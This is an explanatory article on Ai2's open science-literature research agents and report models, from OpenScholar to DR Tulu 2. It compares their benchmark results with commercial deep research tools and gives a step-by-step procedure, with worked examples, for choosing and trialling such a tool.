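The OpenScholar study tested neither current models nor deep research tools, so in May 2026 Turner called it an open question whether a search system specialised in science still had an advantage. He also quoted a general remark about benchmarks that if a weaker model comes close to passing one, a better model will often pass it later, so we learn little from the gap between them.

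Turner's description of the study is accurate. Ai2 had already given a partial answer in February, when the *Nature* article came out, writing that its goal from the start had been a system that scientists could inspect, validate and extend. On that view, it matters less whether a 2024 model can beat a 2026 one than whether people can use its parts to build something that can, though Ai2 has done most of that building itself so far.

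### What Ai2 built next

| System | What it takes over | What changed | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (2025) | Search of full-text passages, reranking | Claude writes the report section by section | Code |
| Asta (August 2025) | ScholarQA, as its report function | A platform with further research tools | Agents and evaluation framework |
| AstaBench (October 2025) | OpenScholar's computer science test, revised as ScholarQA-CS2 | Adds ten other tests, from paper search to whole research projects | Tests, code and logs |
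| DR Tulu (November 2025) | Users' questions, passage search | The model decides what to search for and when to stop | Model, data and code |
| AstaBrief-8B (October 2026) | A small model that writes from retrieved passages | One pass, no revision | Weights under Apache 2.0, data for non-commercial use |
| DR Tulu 2 (December 2026) | DR Tulu's multi-step search | Half the size, trained in simulated search | Model, data and code |

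ScholarQA keeps OpenScholar's search but replaces its draft-and-revise loop. *AstaBrief, Ai2가 공개한, 과학 문헌 인용 보고서를 Claude 기반 모드보다 3.5배 빠르게* (Park [박], 2026), a Korean guide to Ai2's later work, describes ScholarQA's three writing steps. The language model copies useful quotations from the retrieved passages, drafts an outline that assigns each quotation to a section, and then writes the sections one at a time, using the earlier ones as context. The default model is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so anyone can run the code, but most users will pay a company to generate the text.

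Asta offers ScholarQA on a website alongside other tools. Its paper search normally runs in a fast mode that retrieves fewer papers. According to Ai2's user guide, users can ask it to "work harder", which takes two to three minutes. When Asta launched, Ai2 promised that users could trace every output to its sources.

DR Tulu departs further from OpenScholar, which follows the same steps for every question. It chooses between searching the web, searching for papers and opening a page, up to ten times per question in the published tests. It began as Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-5 supplied about 16,000 worked examples of searching and answering, some based on questions people had sent to OpenScholar. DR Tulu then learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning.

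OpenScholar-8B learned only from examples, whereas DR Tulu was also trained with reinforcement learning. For each practice question, DR Tulu wrote several answers. Another language model compared them, consulted the documents DR Tulu had found, and wrote new marking criteria for that question. Some criteria penalised bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to raise the citation score. The training software dropped any criterion on which all the answers scored the same, because it gave the model nothing to learn from. According to *DR Tulu*, the starting model scored 57.2 on ScholarQA-CS2 with the same search tools, 72.3 after training on worked examples and 88.3 after reinforcement learning.

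AstaBrief goes back to a simpler design: it receives a question and a set of excerpts, and writes the whole report in one pass. This fits the OpenScholar team's finding that the feedback loop added little once a small model had special training. In *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* (Wiggers, 2026), Ai2 explains that scientists often return to Asta's reports and use them as working documents, so a report mustn't overstate a study's conclusions.

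AstaBrief runs as Asta's Fast mode, and Ai2 also offers it for download. It takes 51 seconds on average to produce a report, including the search, compared with 179 seconds in Thinking mode, which uses Claude. The model was trained first on 39,500 examples and then on 6,600 pairs of reports on the same question. According to Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B*, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each picked the better report in a pair, and Ai2 kept only the pairs on which they agreed.

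AstaBrief's Apache licence doesn't have the restrictions that Meta's licence places on OpenScholar-8B. A company can sell a service that runs AstaBrief, but it can't use Ai2's training examples commercially. Park also found some practical problems. The recommended prompt states that the year is 2025 and lets the model add statements from memory, marked "(LLM Memory)", which readers need to check separately. The sample code loads an earlier version of the model and then fails with an error.

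### How DR Tulu 2 learned to search

During training, a research agent can make more than 100 searches for each attempt at a question and about 10 million over a full run. For the first DR Tulu, search fees alone came to around $5,000 per run, and search companies' rate limits slowed training.

Ai2's solution was to give the model a private copy of the part of the web it was likely to need. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, call the method DR-Anything. It has four steps:

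1. The developers supply a collection of documents and at least 100 starting points, such as names or users' questions.
2. A research agent explores the collection from each starting point and writes a question, along with a way to mark the answer.
3. The software predicts what a learner would search for, runs those searches once on the real web, and stores the pages.
4. The new model practises on the stored pages, with a local search engine in place of a commercial one.

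The simulated search engine returns real pages. Training on pages stored for likely searches worked better than training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. A weaker local search engine also produced a better agent than a stronger one, apparently because the model learned to keep searching when its first search failed.

In a comparison of the two methods, training in simulation instead of on the live web cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average time spent waiting for searches from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds per attempt. This made longer practice affordable, with up to 150 tool uses per attempt. Across the three training areas (general web search, company finance and scientific literature), accuracy on live searches rose from 27.5% before training to 38.2% after simulated practice, compared with 35.4% after practice on the live web.

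The finished DR Tulu 2 model has 4 billion parameters and started from Qwen3.5-4B. It averages 49.3% on ten benchmarks, while the best earlier open research agent averages 39.6%. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times as large, is only 0.9 points ahead. The questions are hard, and DR Tulu 2 still misses about half of them. It scores 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research, a test of scientific research problems.

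DR Tulu 2 costs less than 25 cents per question, according to Ai2's chart of accuracy against cost. The calculation uses the price of the untrained Qwen model and assumes discounts for repeated text. It leaves out the cost of a second model that some agents use to summarise web pages, so a real bill could be higher. The licence is Apache 2.0, according to Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*.

### Results on shared tests

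ScholarQA-CS2 is the only test that has been run on both OpenScholar-8B and several commercial research tools. It has 100 computer science questions and scores both the content of an answer and its citations. In the table, the results for DR Tulu, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 with web search come from *DR Tulu*, and the rest come from Bragg and colleagues.

| System | Model version | Score |
|---|---|---|
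| DR Tulu | DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 |
| ScholarQA in Asta | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 |
| ScholarQA in Asta | Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2 |
| Elicit | Not disclosed | 85.5 |
| SciSpace Deep Review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6 |
| Simple search agent | GPT-5 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI deep research | o3 and o4-mini versions | 79.4 |
| GPT-5 with web search | GPT-5 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.8 |
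| Perplexity deep research | Sonar | 67.3 |
| OpenScholar | OpenScholar-8B | 58.0 |
| Simple search agent | GPT-4o | 53.3 |

This supports Turner's suspicion. By 2025, OpenScholar-8B was 21 points behind OpenAI's deep research tool and 27 behind Elicit. Its margin of error is 2.6 points, so chance can't explain either gap. But it had the best score of the three AstaBench entries that used open-weight models. The other two ran Llama 4 Scout as a general agent and scored 39.6 and 24.8.

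The table also supports Ai2's reply, because DR Tulu is about the same size as OpenScholar-8B and scores 30 points higher. However, Ai2 wrote the test, and its own systems take the top places. Bragg and colleagues say that ScholarQA, Elicit and SciSpace lead because of their citation scores. A buyer who cares more about the quality of the explanation might rank the tools differently. The companies' tools also used their own search, so a higher score could come from a better model or a better collection.

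Results from other tests are closer. OpenAI's tool beat DR Tulu on HealthBench (53.8 to 52.8), ResearchQA (79.2 to 75.7) and DeepResearchBench (46.9 to 45.4). DR Tulu's average over all four tests is 0.7 points higher because of its large lead on ScholarQA-CS2, but without that test OpenAI's tool would be ahead by 2 points. DR Tulu's developers worked with medical experts on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave more of the facts the experts wanted, while DR Tulu was competitive in how well its sources supported its claims.

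Bragg and colleagues' results are also relevant to Turner's question about specialised systems. The same simple search agent scored 53.3 with GPT-4o, 66.4 with o3 and 79.8 with GPT-5. ScholarQA didn't improve in the same way, scoring 85.9 with GPT-5 and slightly more with two other models. Bragg and colleagues suggest that special-purpose workflows may become less valuable if this pattern continues. The trend covers only three models, but a specialised system's lead in 2025 is still weak evidence that it leads today.

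The other published comparison involving OpenScholar looks much worse for it. *DeepScholar-Bench* asked systems to write the related-work sections of 63 recent papers and combined seven scores, *s*, into a geometric mean:

$$M = (s_1 \cdot s_2 \cdots s_7)^{1/7}$$

OpenScholar scored 0.042 overall and OpenAI's o3 deep research tool 0.309. But the researchers ran OpenScholar with Llama 4 Scout and let every system search only arXiv, so this run used neither OpenScholar-8B nor the OpenScholar datastore. Its text covered 27.8% of the key facts, more than any other system with the same model. However, its sources scored only 0.017 out of 1 for relevance, and because the individual scores are multiplied together, a few near zero make the overall score low. The result shows the risk of connecting OpenScholar to an unfamiliar search service, but it is weak evidence about the original system.

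AstaBrief's results depend on the test too. Park reports that it did about as well as Asta's Thinking mode and DR Tulu on ScholarQA-CS2. On DeepScholar-Bench, which comes from outside Ai2, its citation precision was 45, compared with 61 for Thinking mode and 63 for DR Tulu. Someone who chooses Fast mode may therefore spend some of the time it saves on extra citation checks.

### Comparisons that are missing

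No published test seems to compare OpenScholar-8B with any commercial research tool as sold in late 2026. The AstaBench result is the closest, but OpenAI has since withdrawn the deep research models it covered. Their replacements are more likely to be better than worse on literature questions, judging by the trend in the simple agent's scores.

Ai2's newer models have the same problem. Ai2 did most of AstaBrief's training and testing in 2025 and hasn't repeated the full evaluation against current models. DR Tulu 2's main comparison is with other open models, so its score of 49.3% doesn't show how it compares with a paid service. That score also isn't comparable to the first DR Tulu's average of 65.6 across four tests, because the benchmarks are different.

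Researchers still need OpenScholar-8B if they want to repeat the *Nature* study or measure how much a later system has improved on the model. For new literature questions, the evidence favours DR Tulu or ScholarQA among the open tools. OpenScholar's datastore has stayed more useful than the model because people can search it with newer software and pass the results to a newer language model to write the answer.

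### A procedure for choosing

Buyers can use published scores to narrow their options, then run a short trial to see how a tool handles their own subject, which the scores can't show. Most of the work in a trial is deciding beforehand what would count as a good result.

Choosing a tool starts with defining the task. "Help with the literature" is too vague, because a quick introduction, a paragraph of related work and a systematic review need different tools. It helps to write down what a finished answer should contain.

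**2. How much of the literature must the answer cover?** Deep research tools are selective. When *ReportBench* (2025) gave them the topics of published surveys, OpenAI's tool found 3.3% of the surveys' references. Gemini's found 3.6%, although it made three times as many cited statements as OpenAI's. A long reference list is therefore poor evidence of a thorough search. Anyone who needs nearly every relevant study should search databases and use an AI tool only to look for additional studies.

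Questions that would reveal an invention or patient data must stay private, which limits the choice to systems that run entirely on the user's own computers. DR Tulu doesn't qualify by default, because it sends searches to Google and Semantic Scholar.

**4. The choice also depends on whether someone must be able to repeat the answer.** Answers from commercial tools and Asta vary between runs. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta the same ten questions twice and found notable changes in the papers it cited. Saving each report is enough for most purposes, but a published method may require a fixed model and stored search results.

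5. The next step is to **estimate the volume and the budget**, which should include the time needed to check citations. For a few reports a month, that time will cost more than the reports.

These answers usually leave two or three candidates:

| Main requirement | Candidates |
|---|---|
| A few reports a month, no technical help | Asta, a commercial research tool |
| Questions must stay private | AstaBrief or OpenScholar-8B with a local collection, DR Tulu with local search tools |
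| Repeatable answers | The same systems, with saved searches |
| News, company or government sources as well as papers | DR Tulu, DR Tulu 2, a commercial research tool |
| Thousands of cheap answers | DR Tulu, OpenScholar-8B |
| Many paywalled papers | A service with access to them, or a local system with licensed copies |

**6. You can test the tools on 10 to 20 questions whose answers you know.** Before running any tool, it helps to list about five papers that a good answer to each question should cite. The set should include a recent topic, a topic on which experts disagree and a question that the literature can't answer. A confident answer to the last one is a serious failure. Keeping the questions off the public web prevents developers from training on them.

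**7. Checking the citations.** It helps to check five random citations from each answer, first for whether the paper exists and then for whether the cited passage supports the whole sentence. An overall impression isn't enough. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) reports a claim-by-claim audit in which strong systems could leave out key evidence and attribute claims to the wrong source while their general quality scores stayed the same. The writing step was partly at fault, and replacing only that step in three systems cut hallucinated claims by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5.

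If none of the *n* citations checked is fake, the true rate of fakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 75 citations, that limit is about 4%.

**8. Decide by a rule set in advance.** The rule might be to reject any tool with a fake citation or with more than one unsupported citation in ten, and then take the one that gives more good answers. Small differences mean little. If two tools are equally good, the chance that one of them wins at least *w* of *n* questions, leaving out ties, is

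$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{n-w} \binom{n}{k} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

If two tools are equally good, a 12-question comparison will still produce a split of 9–3 or wider about 15% of the time, and 10–2 or wider about 4% of the time. If neither tool wins at least 10 of the 12 questions, it makes sense to choose on price or convenience.

### A doctoral student

Suppose an ecology student is starting a thesis on drought and soil fungi. She wants to learn the main findings quickly and later write a literature chapter. She expects to ask 30 questions a month, can spend $20, and has no server. Her hypothesis is confidential, but she can ask about the general topic without mentioning it. Nobody needs to reproduce her early reading, so saved copies of the reports are enough.

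This rules out self-hosting. She compares Asta's Thinking mode with a research tool her university already pays for. For the trial, she writes 12 questions, eight from her master's thesis and four from a review by her supervisor, and lists 60 papers the answers should cite. She then checks 60 citations from each tool, which takes four hours at two minutes per citation.

Imagine that she gets these results:

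| | Asta | University's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected papers found, of 60 | 31 | 36 |
| Fake citations, of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Citations that support their sentence, of 60 | 55 | 54 |
| Better answer, of 12 | 5 | 7 |

Both tools stay within her limit of one unsupported citation in ten, and a 7–5 result could easily be luck, so she should pick the one whose citations are easier to check. A link to the passage is quicker to check than a link to a whole article, and she will be checking them every week. If both tools are equally easy to check, she can use the university's tool for its slightly better coverage and keep Asta for a second opinion.

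Neither tool found much more than half of the papers she already knew. For the thesis chapter, she should also run a database search with a librarian's help and follow the reference lists of the best papers. If her department asks for a systematic review, the database search becomes the main method.

### A university library

A single tool is unlikely to suit a whole library, because its users have conflicting needs. They may range from first-year students to a medical group with unpublished trial data. The library can offer separate services for general questions, confidential questions and systematic reviews. Librarians should continue to handle the systematic reviews, because the research tools found so few of the expected references.

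For general questions, the library can compare Asta with two commercial products. It writes 20 questions, four from each faculty, including some whose best sources are older books or papers in other languages. Two librarians judge the answers without knowing which tool produced them. A tool needs to win on 15 of the 20 questions before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The library should also check the results for each faculty, because a tool with a good average may do well in medicine but fail in history. Four questions per faculty are too few to rank the tools but enough to reveal a serious failure, which the library can follow up with more questions.

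McGuire and colleagues' test with a library login is another reason to include subscription content in the trial. The library should ask each company whether its tool can use the university's subscriptions and whether the publishers' contracts allow it.

Confidential questions need a private system. A library could run AstaBrief on its own server and have it write from passages in OpenScholar's datastore. This combination is untested, and the library would need a programmer to connect the two and correct the sample code. AstaBrief's developers also removed non-English questions from its training data, so it may work poorly for a modern languages department.

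DR Tulu is the more flexible option. infoDOCKET's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence Releases Ai2 DR Tulu* (2025) reprints Ai2's explanation that users can add local search, readers for particular websites or specialist databases without retraining the model. The library could replace the Google and Semantic Scholar tools with its own index and add articles that its contracts allow it to process. It should then disconnect the server from the internet during a test question to confirm that no data leaves the building.

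The medical group might start by testing both systems on the same questions for three months. It could also test DR Tulu 2 because it is smaller, but the library would have to check its citations closely, since its headline scores measure the accuracy of answers. If the group asks only a handful of questions in that time, a librarian can answer them by hand for less than the cost of a server.

The library should keep its 20 questions and run them again whenever a supplier changes its model. If the results are bad, the library may have to switch to another company if it uses a commercial product, but with the private system it can replace the writing model and keep its collection and search tools.
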